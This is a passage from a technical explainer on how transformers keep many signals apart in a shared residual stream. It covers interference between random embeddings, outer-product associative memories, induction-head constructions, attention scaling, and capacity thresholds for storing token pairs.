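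The largest overlap between random vectors, μ, is of order √((ln N)/d), so this condition requires a width of order k² log N. For 26 signals from GPT-2's vocabulary, μ would have to be below 0.019. By the packing bound, random vectors achieve this at a width of about 121,000, more than twice the width one-hot vectors need. No vectors achieve it at width 768, because the Welch bound puts μ at 0.036 or more. Even vectors that reached that minimum would meet the condition for at most 13 signals. Random vectors at this width have a μ above 0.2, so they meet it only for pairs.

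The two rules differ because the guarantee allows all the errors to have the same sign. For any absent token, the stream could contain the 26 other tokens whose embeddings overlap with it most. Each would add about 0.13 to the absent token's reading, for a total of about 3.3, over three times the contribution of a signal that is present.

Such a set is extremely unlikely if the embeddings are drawn without regard to the text, as frozen embeddings are. Training removes this protection because it adjusts the embeddings to the same text that determines which tokens occur together.

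### Unequal lengths and dependent signals

The formula √(k/d) applies when all signals have length 1. If their lengths are a₁, …, a_k, the noise becomes √((a₁² + … + a_k²)/d), so a signal of length 10 causes as much interference as 100 signals of length 1. At width 768, if a unit signal is added to a single signal of length 10, the readings for absent tokens would reach about 1.7, which is higher than the unit signal's expected reading of 1.

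Gaussian embeddings slightly violate the assumption of equal lengths even before training. In Frady and colleagues' formula for small k, this variation in length adds as much noise to a signal's own read-out as two more signals would. Vectors with ±1/√d entries avoid this problem because they all have the same length. Thomas and colleagues' packing bound accounts for unequal lengths by multiplying the width in the exponent by κ, the smallest squared length divided by the largest. For Gaussian vectors, κ approaches 1 as the width grows.

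Independence matters more because it makes the errors cancel. If two signals in the sum each have an inner product of 0.5 with the same absent candidate, together they raise that candidate's read-out to 1, whatever the width. Remapping produces new directions only if the matrix is unrelated to the vectors it multiplies. Frady and colleagues also require that their recurrent matrix take many steps to return a vector to an earlier direction, and they warn that their assumptions fail for extremely long sequences.

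### Better ways of decoding the same sum

The read-outs so far test each candidate separately and treat everything else in the stream as noise. A decoder that accounts for the other signals can do better. Frady and colleagues also derive the best linear read-out, which corrects for correlations between signals much as the inverse of G does. It helps mainly when the number of possible signals is at most about the width, because their vectors can then be linearly independent.

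Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, covers cases with more possible signals than coordinates, where only a few signals are present. Its methods search for a small set of signals that reproduces the whole vector. A simple one, matching pursuit, finds the candidate with the largest read-out, subtracts it from the vector and repeats. In the 26-signal example, correctly removing half of the signals reduces the noise for the remaining ones from 0.18 to 0.13. Frady and colleagues cite earlier work in which such methods recovered sequences with more time steps than the network had neurons, provided that most steps were empty.

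Bietti and colleagues mention compressed sensing as one way a network could identify the set of tokens in a sum. This decoding is nonlinear and often takes many steps, whereas an attention matrix computes its scores from products of the stream vectors in a single step. A head's scores therefore depend on the plain read-outs, including their noise.

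## How does a weight matrix pick one signal out of the sum?

An inner product compares the stream with one embedding, while a weight matrix makes many such comparisons at once. Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of embeddings so that the first retrieves the second. The stored pairs determine which signals the matrix picks out of the sum.

### Storing pairs as outer products

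The outer product of two vectors v and u is the matrix vuᵀ, whose entry in row r and column c is coordinate r of v times coordinate c of u. Multiplying it by a vector x gives

(vuᵀ)x = (u · x) v,

which is v scaled by the read-out for u in x. An associative memory is a weighted sum of outer products,

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ,

where the uᵢ are input embeddings, the vⱼ are output embeddings and αᵢⱼ is the strength of the pair. If the inputs are orthonormal and so are the outputs, then vⱼᵀWuᵢ is exactly αᵢⱼ. With near-orthogonal embeddings it is approximately αᵢⱼ. The idea is much older than transformers, and Bietti and colleagues note its similarity to the correlation matrix memories that Kohonen described in 1972.

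Because W is linear, it acts on each signal in a sum separately. Let u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose W stores only the pair that maps u₁ to v₁. Then W = v₁u₁ᵀ, with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). If the stream is u₁ + u₂ = (1, 1), the product is (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly v₁, so u₂ contributes nothing. A matrix therefore selects the signals it stores pairs for and ignores the others. If W also stored a pair for u₂, it would return the sum of both outputs.

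Linearity is also a restriction. As Bietti and colleagues point out, W must map u₁ + u₂ to Wu₁ + Wu₂, so it can't give the combination any output other than that sum. Recalling a fact may require a different output, since the subject and the relation can be separate signals in the stream. An MLP can produce one. In Bietti and colleagues' construction, each neuron computes the read-out for one combination, subtracts a threshold b and outputs zero if the result is negative. The threshold also removes any interference smaller than b, which an attention matrix can't do.

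### Two sources of interference

With random embeddings, the stored pairs and the signals in the stream both add errors. Suppose W stores M pairs of unit vectors, each with strength 1, and the stream h holds u₁ and k − 1 other signals for which W stores nothing. Testing the result against v₁ gives

v₁ᵀWh = 1 + u₁ · (the other signals) + Σᵢ≥₂ (v₁ · vᵢ)(uᵢ · h).

The 1 is the wanted term. The next term is the interference that the other signals would cause in a plain read-out, with a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/d). The last term comes from the other stored pairs. Each contributes a product of two small numbers, so one pair adds little, but the sum over M pairs has a standard deviation of about √(Mk)/d.

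At width 128, each extra signal in the sum adds 1/128 to the noise variance through the wanted pair. Each extra stored pair adds only k/128², where k is the number of signals in the sum, so stored pairs become a serious source of noise when their number is comparable to the width.

### The induction head in both streams

An induction head needs three matrices, which Bietti and colleagues constructed for an additive stream and Nichani and colleagues for a concatenated one. As before, e and p are token and positional embeddings, and W₁ is the first head's value-output matrix. Let V be the second head's frozen value matrix, and let o_k be the output embedding of token k. The model's score for k as the next token is the dot product of o_k with the final stream.

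| Task | Concatenated stream | Additive stream |
|---|---|---|
| First head: find the previous position | Position-position block, with β₁ at row t, column t − 1 | A₁ = β₁ Σ p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ |
| Second head: find where the current token was the previous one | Token-token block, β₂ times the identity | A₂ = β₂ Σ e_k (W₁e_k)ᵀ |
| Output: predict the token found there | Output block, the identity | O = Σ o_k (Ve_k)ᵀ |

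The query is on the left in all the matrices, although the appendix of Bietti and colleagues puts the key there. They also set β₁ = β₂ = 1 and sum only over trigger tokens in A₂, which are the tokens that can start a repeated pair in their data. Nichani and colleagues allow any map from positions to earlier positions, and the table shows the case where each position maps to the one before it.

The two columns are related by a simple rule. The matrix Z from the equivalence theorem has one column for each possible signal, z₁, z₂ and so on. If B is an attention matrix of the concatenated model, the corresponding additive matrix is

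A = ZBZᵀ = Σ B_rc z_r z_cᵀ,

so each non-zero entry of a block becomes one outer product. The entry β₁ at row t and column t − 1 becomes β₁ p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ, and a block with 255 such entries becomes a sum of 255 outer products. In the second attention matrix, row k stands for a position's own token and has the vector e_k. The matching column stands for the token that the first head fetched, and its vector is W₁e_k. Each 1 in the output block pairs the vector of a fetched token with an output embedding in the same way.

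The rule also gives the error. The additive score of two positions is h̃ᵢᵀ(GBG)h̃ⱼ, where G = ZᵀZ is the Gram matrix. If G is the identity, this equals the concatenated score. If G = I + E, then

GBG = B + EB + BE + EBE.

The terms EB and BE contain one small inner product for each stored pair, and EBE contains two.

In an example of the additive version, position j − 1 holds token a and position j holds token b. The last position, T, holds a again, after some token c. We set β₁ = β₂ = 1 and assume for now that there is no interference and that each head attends only to its highest-scoring key.

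1. The stream at position j starts as e_b + p_j. Multiplying it by A₁ᵀ gives p_{j−1}, so the key at position j − 1 has the highest score. The first head adds W₁(e_a + p_{j−1}) to the stream at j.
2. The stream at T is now e_a + p_T + W₁(e_c + p_{T−1}). Multiplying it by A₂ᵀ gives W₁e_a. Position j contains this signal, so it gets a score of 1.
3. The second head multiplies all four signals at position j by V and then by O. O has a pair for Ve_b but none for the other three, so it returns o_b.
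4. The read-out for o_b in the final stream is 1, and the model predicts b.

The second head uses two of the four signals at position j: W₁e_a to find the position and e_b to make the prediction. The concatenated stream stores these signals in separate blocks of coordinates, while the summed stream stores them along separate directions in the same coordinates.

### How noisy the attention scores are

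Interference is larger in an attention score than in a plain read-out, because the query and the key are both sums. Let each hold k signals, and let the matrix store M pairs of strength 1. For a wrong key, EB and BE each contribute a variance of about k/d, and EBE contributes about Mk²/d². The total is

variance ≈ 2k/d + Mk²/d².

The table applies this estimate to the two attention matrices with d = 128 and T = 256, the sizes Bietti and colleagues used. The largest of 255 independent Gaussian values is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The approximation √(2 ln N) gives 3.3, which is too high for so few values. The right key's expected score is 1 in every row.

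| Matrix | k | M | Typical wrong-key score | Largest of 255 wrong-key scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, if the stream held only positions | 1 | 255 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| A₁, with tokens and positions | 2 | 255 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| A₂, if the first head works perfectly | 4 | 65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

With position embeddings alone, A₁ would nearly always rank the right key first. Adding the token embeddings raises the highest score among the wrong keys to about 0.86, although A₁ stores no pair that involves a token. The right key's score also varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 for Gaussian embeddings. By these estimates, the right key would score highest at the last position only about two times in three. The second head stores only a quarter as many pairs but is even noisier, because its queries and keys each hold four signals.

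A wider stream reduces the wrong scores for A₁. At GPT-2's sizes, with 1,024 positions and a width of 768, the typical wrong score falls to 0.11 and the largest to about 0.36, if the stream still holds only one token and one position.

So the plain sum of outer products is a poor choice of matrix at width 128. It gives every wanted pair a strength of 1 and every other pair a strength of 0, regardless of which embeddings overlap. A₁ has 16,384 adjustable entries, and a better choice of them can give negative strengths to the pairs that cause the worst confusions. The models that Bietti and colleagues trained at this width reached near-perfect accuracy on the repeated pairs, so training must find a better matrix than the plain sum.

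Real heads work in fewer dimensions than these estimates assume. A head usually computes its scores from short queries and keys, which have 64 coordinates each in GPT-2. In an appendix, Bietti and colleagues show that a product of two such narrow matrices can still store the same pairs if the embeddings remain nearly orthogonal after the head reduces them to d′ coordinates. Typical overlaps are then about 1/√d′, or 0.125 for a GPT-2 head, compared with 0.036 in the full stream.

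### What the softmax does to the errors

Because a head uses its scores only through the softmax, even perfect scores can produce poor attention weights. Suppose the right key has a score of 1 and the other n − 1 keys have a score of 0, and a factor β multiplies all the scores. The right key then gets the weight

e^β / (e^β + n − 1).

The usual division by the square root of the key's dimension can be absorbed into β. With β = 1 and 256 keys, the right key gets 1.05% of the attention. Wang and Sato (2025) find the same dilution in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, where they analyse Bietti and colleagues' construction with all unwanted inner products set to exactly zero. The dilution carries over into the next layer. If position 256 receives 1.05% of the previous token's signal, the second head's score for that position is about 0.01 instead of 1.

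Larger scores solve this problem, as in the lookup of Bhattamishra and colleagues. To give the correct key 90% of the attention among n keys, β must be at least ln(9(n − 1)), which is 7.7 for 256 keys and 16 for a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, the gap between high and low scores must grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. In a concatenated stream, making β larger than necessary does no harm, because every wrong key in this example scores exactly 0. Nichani and colleagues let β₁ and β₂ go to infinity in their construction, so each head copies exactly the positions it should. When they train the model on sequences in which each token depends on the one before, β₂ grows to the order of log T.

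In an additive stream, β multiplies the interference as well as the signal. The ratio of two keys' weights is the exponential of β times the difference between their scores, so a larger β favours whichever key has the higher score. The following example has 256 keys. One is correct, one is a rival with a score of 0.86, and the other 254 have a score of 0.

| β | Right key scores 1: weight of right key / rival | Right key scores 0.8: weight of right key / rival |
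|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% / 0.9% | 0.9% / 0.9% |
| 10 | 79% / 20% | 34% / 63% |
| 30 | 98.5% / 1.5% | 14% / 86% |

Scaling the scores up by a large β gives nearly all of the attention to the key with the highest score, even if its lead is narrow. If that is the wrong key, the head copies almost entirely from the wrong position. A moderate β does less harm in this case because the right signal still reaches the stream at reduced strength.

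Noise alone can also produce sharp attention, so a sharp attention pattern doesn't prove that the matrix picks out the right key. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) shows that, for n keys whose scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1, multiplying the scores by a factor well above √(log n) concentrates attention on the single highest score. For 255 keys and a standard deviation of 0.31, the corresponding threshold is √(2 ln n) divided by the standard deviation, or about 11.

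The threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the number of competitors close to the maximum score determines the threshold. This explains why earlier analyses found different laws, from √(log n) to (log n)².

Scaling causes another difficulty when several keys are correct. If a token has appeared twice before, the second head should attend equally to the two positions that followed it. It does so in the concatenated stream of Nichani and colleagues, and the model predicts the average of what followed. Wang and Sato similarly find that with large β the in-context part of the prediction depends only on how often each continuation has occurred. Both results rely on the correct keys having exactly equal scores. If interference makes two of those scores differ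 by 0.2 before scaling, then at β = 20 one key gets 55 times as much attention as the other, and the prediction reflects almost entirely one continuation instead of the average.

Length-dependent scaling is also a practical technique. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution of attention as the obstacle when a model searches a very large collection of documents. One remedy it considers, SSMax, multiplies the scores by a constant times log N, where N reflects the size of the collection. This counters dilution but leaves the ranking unchanged. Another remedy restricts attention to a shortlist of the highest-scoring documents, which removes most of the competitors but fails if the right document isn't on the shortlist.

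### Why gradient descent produces sums of outer products

Nobody writes these matrices by hand in a real model, but the first lemma of Bietti and colleagues explains why training might produce them. In its setup, a matrix W predicts a token y from a token z, the embeddings are fixed, and candidate k gets the score o_kᵀWe_z. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities p̂(k|z), and the loss is the negative log probability of the right token. The gradient follows in three steps.

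1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of k is p̂(k|z) − 1 if k is the right token and p̂(k|z) if it is not.
2. The derivative of the score with respect to W is the outer product o_k e_zᵀ.
3. Multiplying the two, summing over k and averaging over the data gives

∇L = Σ_k E_z[(p̂(k|z) − p(k|z)) o_k e_zᵀ],

where p(k|z) is the true probability of k after z and E_z is the average over z.

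Every gradient is a weighted sum of outer products of embeddings, so the trained matrix is also such a sum, plus a multiple of its random starting value W₀. The starting value matters little in a wide stream because uᵀW₀v is of order 1/√d for any pair of embeddings u and v.

Training can improve on the plain sum because gradient descent strengthens a pair if the model gives it too little probability and weakens it if the model gives it too much. When interference raises the score of a wrong output k for the input z, p̂(k|z) is too high, and the next step subtracts a multiple of o_k e_zᵀ. The problem is convex in W, so with suitable step sizes gradient descent approaches the lowest loss that any matrix can reach with these embeddings.

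The lemma concerns a single matrix, but *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) proves a related result for attention-based transformers with many layers. For the first training steps, on the order of 1/η of them, where η is the learning rate, all the weights stay close to the leading terms of their gradients. These terms combine three tables of statistics from the training text, which the paper calls bigram, interchangeability and context mappings. The result holds only for this early phase, after which the layers can develop differently.

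Early in training, a weight matrix stores rare pairs more weakly than frequent ones. Suppose pair i has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1, as word frequencies roughly do. After one gradient step from zero, the right output for input i has a score of about i^(−a), up to a common factor. On the same scale, the most frequent pair has a strength of 1 and adds interference of about 1/√d. The right output therefore scores highest only if i^(−a) is greater than about 1/√d, which limits i to about d^(1/(2a)).

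*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit up to logarithmic factors for Gaussian embeddings. It also compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that splits the gradient into orthogonal directions and gives them nearly equal strength. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) had observed that Muon strengthens frequent and rare facts at the same rate when embeddings are orthogonal. With random embeddings, the directions no longer correspond to single facts, but Kim and colleagues show that Muon keeps its advantage. For a = 1.5, one step of gradient descent stores about d^(1/3) pairs and one step of Muon stores about d^(4/3), though gradient descent catches up with more steps.

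### How training filters out irrelevant signals

The second lemma of Bietti and colleagues covers inputs that are sums of signals, of which perhaps only one helps to predict the output. For an arbitrary input vector x and label y, the gradient is

∇L = Σ_k p(y = k) o_k (μ̂_k − μ_k)ᵀ.

Here μ_k is the average input among examples with label k. To get μ̂_k, we weight each input x by p̂(k|x), the model's probability for label k, average over all inputs, and divide the result by p(y = k). The gradient depends on the inputs only through these averages, so any signal with the same average for every label can cancel.

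In their example, the input is the sum of a token embedding and a positional embedding, x = e_y + p_t, and the label is the token itself. The N tokens are equally likely, and the position is random and independent of the token. The average token and positional embeddings are ē and p̄. The weight matrix starts at W = 0, where the model gives every label probability 1/N.

1. The average input for label k is μ_k = e_k + p̄, since the token is always k and the position can be anything.
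2. The model treats all inputs alike, so μ̂_k is the average of all inputs, ē + p̄.
3. The difference is μ_k − μ̂_k = e_k − ē. The positional part has cancelled.
4. One gradient step of size η gives W = (η/N) Σ o_k (e_k − ē)ᵀ.

Applying this matrix to e_y + p_t gives about η/N for the right label and close to 0 for the others. Training has made the matrix nearly insensitive to the position, although every training input contained one.

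Ignoring a signal in this way doesn't remove its interference, because the vector p_t still overlaps slightly with every e_k. With 65 tokens and width 128, the typical score of a wrong label is about 0.18 of the right label's expected score, and the largest is about 0.4. This is low enough for one step to produce a nearly perfect classifier.

The positions cancel exactly only with unlimited data. With n examples of label k, their average position differs from p̄ by a vector of length about 1/√n. At n = 100, the matrix associates label k with an accidental mixture of positions that is a tenth as strong as the token. At n = 1, it stores the example's position as strongly as its token. The cancellation also requires the label to be independent of position. If a label occurs mostly at early positions, its average input contains those positions, and the matrix stores them.

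Bietti and colleagues left finite data and finite width as an open question. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, take it up for a one-layer transformer with Gaussian embeddings. Its input is a sequence of L random tokens, one of which carries an extra marker vector, and it must output the label that belongs to the marked token. They prove that three gradient steps, two on the value matrix and one on the attention matrix, are enough if the marker's signal in the attention matrix exceeds several noise terms. For n training sequences and a vocabulary of N tokens, the signal is of order 1/(NL²), and the noise from using a finite sample is of order

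1/(n √L × d × min(d, L)),

up to logarithmic factors. If the sequence is longer than the width, doubling the width reduces the number of sequences needed to overcome this noise by a factor of four. A wider and therefore more orthogonal stream can thus compensate for a smaller sample. Another noise term, which comes from the non-zero average of the token vectors, falls more slowly with width.

### Learning the induction head in three steps

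The same cancellation can produce all three matrices of the induction head. Bietti and colleagues derive this for a simplified model with unlimited data, taking one gradient step on each matrix, starting nearest the output and working backwards. In each sequence one trigger token appears twice, and the label is the token that followed its first appearance.

The first step trains O. Attention is still uniform, so the second head returns an average over the whole sequence. When the label is k, token k is always in the sequence, while every other signal is about equally common whatever the label. The difference of averages therefore isolates Ve_k, and O stores the pair that maps Ve_k to o_k. O also stores an unwanted pair for VW₁e_k, because the first head has already spread copies of token k to later positions. Bietti and colleagues suggest that training may remove this pair once attention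 becomes more selective.

The next step trains A₂. Because O is already trained, the loss falls if the last position attends to positions that hold the label. These come just after the trigger, so the first head's average contains more of the trigger's signal there than at a typical position. A₂ therefore stores e_k(W₁e_k)ᵀ for each trigger k. The last step trains A₁, which learns the pairs p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ because moving the first head's attention to the previous position strengthens that signal.

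Nichani and colleagues find a similar effect in the concatenated stream, where the gradient acts directly on the entries of the position-position block. The entry for positions i and j grows according to a measure of how much information the token at j carries about the token at i. This measure is largest when j is the position that i directly depends on, so the entry for that pair grows fastest.

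Unlike the pairs in the hand-built sum, those in the learned sum vary in strength. In Bietti and colleagues' derivation, the strength of the pair p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ is proportional to the probability that the trigger first appears at position t − 1, divided by t. Late positions therefore get weaker pairs, even though they have more competing keys. Wang and Sato trace the problem to absolute positions, which require a separate pair for every t. They use relative positions instead, so that a single vector r₋₁ marks the key one step back from any query. The first attention matrix then pairs each token with r₋₁, and after one gradient step these pairs are equally strong at every position.

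## How wide must the stream be?

A stream needs a width of order k log N to keep k signals apart when there are N candidates. Width also limits how many pairs an associative memory can store, because a matrix that reads from and writes to a stream of width d has only d² entries to hold them. At a given width, a memory with random embeddings can store more pairs than one with exactly orthogonal embeddings.

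### One matrix, N pairs

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out this budget for a single d × d matrix W. There are N inputs and N outputs, and each input x has its own correct output f(x). The input embeddings e and output embeddings u are independent random unit vectors that stay fixed. W recalls x correctly if the right output gets the highest score:

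u_f(x)ᵀ W e_x > u_yᵀ W e_x for every other output y.

The product We_x can differ from the right output's embedding, as long as its inner product with that embedding is larger than with any other.

Orthogonal embeddings limit W to d pairs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that with random embeddings, the plain sum of outer products recalls every pair with high probability if d² exceeds N by a factor of a large enough power of log N. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition as d² ≥ C·N(log N)⁴, where C is a constant.

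For very wide streams, this allows almost d² pairs, but it guarantees nothing new at ordinary widths. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the condition would guarantee only about 430 pairs at GPT-2's width of 768, where orthogonal inputs allow 768. It would guarantee more than orthogonal inputs allow only above a width of about 5,500. In more encouraging experiments, Nichani, Lee and Bietti trained W, recorded the largest N with at least 99% accuracy, and found that d² grew in proportion to N log N.

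The plain sum's capacity depends on the one-to-one assumption. If the N inputs share only two outputs, about N/2 stored inputs add their overlaps with x to each output's score. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so the noise is about √(N/(2d)). This is as large as the signal once N reaches 2d, so the capacity falls back to the order of d.

### The exact threshold

For Gaussian embeddings, Barnfield and colleagues proved that the dividing line is

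d² = 2N ln N.

As N and d grow, the probability that some matrix W recalls all N pairs approaches 1 if d² is larger than this by any fixed percentage, and 0 if d² is smaller by any fixed percentage. Here W can be any matrix, including one chosen with full knowledge of the embeddings.

The formula follows from the earlier noise estimates. If the right score is about 1, interference from N stored pairs gives the wrong scores a standard deviation of √N/d. The largest wrong score is about √(2 ln N) times that, so it reaches 1 when d = √(2N ln N). The logarithm appears because the right score must exceed every wrong score, not just a typical one.

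Barnfield and colleagues prove that no matrix works below the threshold by rewriting each comparison as a condition on W. The right output scores higher than output y exactly when W has a positive inner product with the matrix (u_f(x) − u_y)e_xᵀ. Below the threshold, they find positive weights for which the weighted sum of a large collection of these matrices is zero. A successful W would need a positive inner product with that sum, which is impossible because the sum is zero.

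Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently found the same threshold, which they write as p log p / d² = 1/2 for p pairs. They simplified the problem by giving each input its own independent set of competing outputs. A fixed matrix then gets one input right with probability 1/p, and all p inputs right with probability exp(−p log p). The task's difficulty is therefore p log p, which has to be balanced against the d² entries of W. They calculated the constant 1/2 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and later proved it for their simplified problem.

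At width 128, d² is 16,384, so N ln N must be about 8,192. This gives N ≈ 1,160 pairs, about nine times the 128 that mutually orthogonal inputs would allow.

The formula is exact only in the limit, and real matrices approach it slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues found that networks of moderate width store more pairs than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction,

d² = N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N),

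based on a simpler model in which all the scores are independent. When they fitted the coefficient −3 to simulations, they got −2.97. At width 128 the corrected formula gives about 1,830 pairs, so 1,160 is probably an underestimate.

The table applies the large-width formulas to the two widths used so far. The text below discusses the plain sum and the weaker criterion in the last row.

| Embeddings and matrix | Formula | Pairs at d = 128 | Pairs at d = 768 |
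|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal inputs | N = d | 128 | 768 |
| Random, plain sum of outer products | d² = 8N ln N | 350 | 8,180 |
| Random, best matrix | d² = 2N ln N | 1,160 | 28,700 |
| Random, best matrix, conjectured correction | d² = N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N) | 1,830 | 41,600 |
| Random, right output near the top 1% | N = 0.123d² | 2,020 | 72,800 |

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, more than the best matrix could handle at width 768. A random one-to-one map over the whole vocabulary would need a width of about 1,040, or about 850 with the correction.

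### How the best matrix beats the plain sum

The plain sum needs four times as many entries per pair because its right scores are noisy too. They average 1 but have the same standard deviation as the wrong scores, √N/d. Among N inputs, the lowest right score falls about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below 1, and the largest wrong score for an input is about as far above 0. To keep the right score higher despite both deviations, √N/d must be half as large as it would need to be if only the wrong scores varied. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum recalls everything if d² exceeds 8N ln N by a fixed percentage.

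A better matrix removes most of the variation in the right scores. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices at width 150 and plotted all their scores. Training had moved the right scores into a narrow group just above the largest wrong score. The wrong scores still followed a Gaussian distribution, so training had not suppressed them. The best matrix gives each pair just enough strength, while the plain sum gives some pairs far more than they need and others too little.

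Barnfield and colleagues use the same principle to build a matrix that reaches the threshold. They split the coordinates into a large block and a small one and store every pair in the large block as a plain sum. For most inputs, the correct output already scores highest by a safe margin. For the rest, they add extra outer products in the small block, scaled to the shortfall. The two blocks use independent coordinates, so these additions barely disturb the other pairs. The construction is meant for the proof rather than for practical use. Its small block takes up a fraction (ln N)^(−1/8) of the width, which for 1,160 pairs is 100 of the 128 coordinates.

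An attention head's narrow queries and keys limit the rank of their product. Giorlandino and colleagues extended their threshold to matrices of rank m. A matrix with half the full rank keeps about nine tenths of a full matrix's capacity, and one with a quarter keeps about three fifths. A GPT-2 head has rank 64 at width 768, one twelfth of the full rank, and by their formula it has about 27% of the capacity, or 8,700 pairs. It has a sixth as many parameters as a full matrix, so it stores more pairs per parameter. Their proof shows that this many pairs fit, but whether a reduced-rank matrix could store more is an open question.

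### Storage per parameter

At width 128, random embeddings use about 14 matrix entries per pair and orthogonal ones use 128. A table that assigns one of N outputs to each of N inputs takes about N log₂ N bits. At the threshold, random embeddings store 0.72 bits of this table per matrix entry at any width, compared with 0.055 bits for 128 orthogonal inputs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that any memory needs at least as many bits as the table, so random embeddings are within a modest factor of the best possible.

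Near-orthogonal embeddings therefore have an advantage over separate coordinates, because they allow a much smaller attention matrix. A concatenated stream can hold 1,160 tokens exactly by giving each its own coordinate, but an attention block that pairs them has 1,160² (about 1.35 million) entries, compared with 16,384 in the additive matrix. Interference makes each score less accurate, but recall only requires the right score to be the highest, and the matrix can use the overlaps to store extra pairs.

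The large block wastes space because transformers store their matrices in full. All but 1,160 of its entries are zero, so a program that stored only the non-zero ones would need little space. The count also leaves out the two embedding tables, each with 1,160 vectors of 128 coordinates. Together they hold 296,960 numbers, 18 times as many as the matrix. Nichani, Lee and Bietti exclude the embeddings because the whole network shares them and they cannot be adjusted to suit a single memory's task.

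The threshold can hold even when the embeddings aren't nearly orthogonal. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that it stays the same for Gaussian embeddings that are stretched in some directions and compressed in others, as long as they cover all d dimensions. W can undo the stretching. The threshold does require the embeddings to be independent of one another.

A weaker definition of recall removes the logarithm. Barnfield and colleagues compare the right score with the average of the strongest wrong scores, such as the top 1%, instead of the single highest. A correct output that passes this test ranks within about the top 1%. They derive a capacity proportional to d², about 0.123d² for a list of 1%, if a vanishing fraction of inputs may fail. At GPT-2's width, that is enough for its whole vocabulary. The criterion suits a memory in an early layer, since later layers can still choose among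 the candidates.

An MLP can also store the pairs, instead of a square matrix. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that an MLP with m hidden neurons, and so 2md weights, can store N pairs if md exceeds N by a factor of a power of log N. A wide MLP can therefore make up for a narrow stream. They show this on a task where a sequence contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. Attention heads add the subject and relation embeddings into one vector, and the MLP maps each combination to its answer. The width d needs to grow only as a power of a logarithm, provided that md is large enough for all the facts and the heads together have enough dimensions to recognize S + R tokens.

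Without the MLP, the value and output matrices have to hold the facts. Each stored token then retrieves the sum of all the answers it could lead to, and the stream must be wide enough to keep those answers distinguishable. In experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, models reached nearly full accuracy when either the attention or the MLP had many parameters.

### Learning the pairs from limited data

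A matrix that can store all the pairs is useful only if training finds it. Theories of training often avoid interference by assuming orthogonal embeddings, which requires the width to be at least as large as the vocabulary. Nichani, Lee and Bietti make this assumption when they turn from capacity to training. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026), which compares optimizers on the same factual-recall task, also makes it.

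For random embeddings, the amount of data affects how many pairs training can store. Kim and colleagues found that Muon outperforms ordinary gradient descent after one step only when the batch is large enough. As the batch grows, gradient descent soon stops improving, while Muon continues to improve.

Vural and colleagues also derive the width that their marked-token task requires. For a vocabulary of N tokens and n training sequences of length L, three gradient steps are enough for the version without an MLP if, up to logarithmic factors,

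d² ≳ max(N, N^(2/3) L^(8/3) / n^(4/3)).

The first term is the storage requirement. The second comes from learning to find the marked token. Token vectors don't average to exactly zero, so every sequence contains roughly the same leftover vector. After a few steps, the attention scores partly reflect each token's overlap with that vector. A wider stream makes these overlaps smaller, and more data weakens the leftover vector's influence on the weights.

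Each token must be the marked one in at least one training sequence, so n must be at least about N log N. With that little data, the storage requirement determines the width as long as L stays below about N^(5/8). If the sequence length equals the vocabulary size (L = N), the second term becomes N², so d must grow in proportion to N. The stream then needs about as many coordinates as it would with one-hot tokens, so random embeddings no longer reduce the width. At this length, increasing the number of sequences to n = N^1.5 lowers the requirement to about d² = N^1.33.

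Simulations gave similar exponents. For L proportional to N, Vural and colleagues measured d² growing as N^2.02 with the smaller data set and as N^1.42 with the larger one. They fitted these exponents to the widths at which accuracy reached 10 to 15%, so the results describe the width at which learning begins rather than the width needed to complete it.

Longer training recovers much of the lost capacity. Vural and colleagues also trained the model for 16 passes over the data with the Adam optimizer and layer normalization. After the first pass, the required width grew roughly as the three-step theory predicts, but by the end it was close to what storage alone requires. More data and shorter sequences still helped at every stage. The long-sequence penalty thus occurs mostly early in training. Their lower bound for a broader class of methods also contains a product of sample size and squared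 width, but it is too weak to show that the full penalty is unavoidable.

Adding an MLP lets the model work with a narrower stream here as well. In the experiments, widening the MLP reduced the required d but increased the total parameter count.

### Frozen and learned embeddings

All these thresholds assume that the output embeddings are unrelated to the input embeddings. If each output had the same embedding as its input, the identity matrix would recall every pair at any width, because a unit vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other unit vector. A model with trainable embeddings can therefore store facts in them, which leaves fewer for the weight matrices to store.

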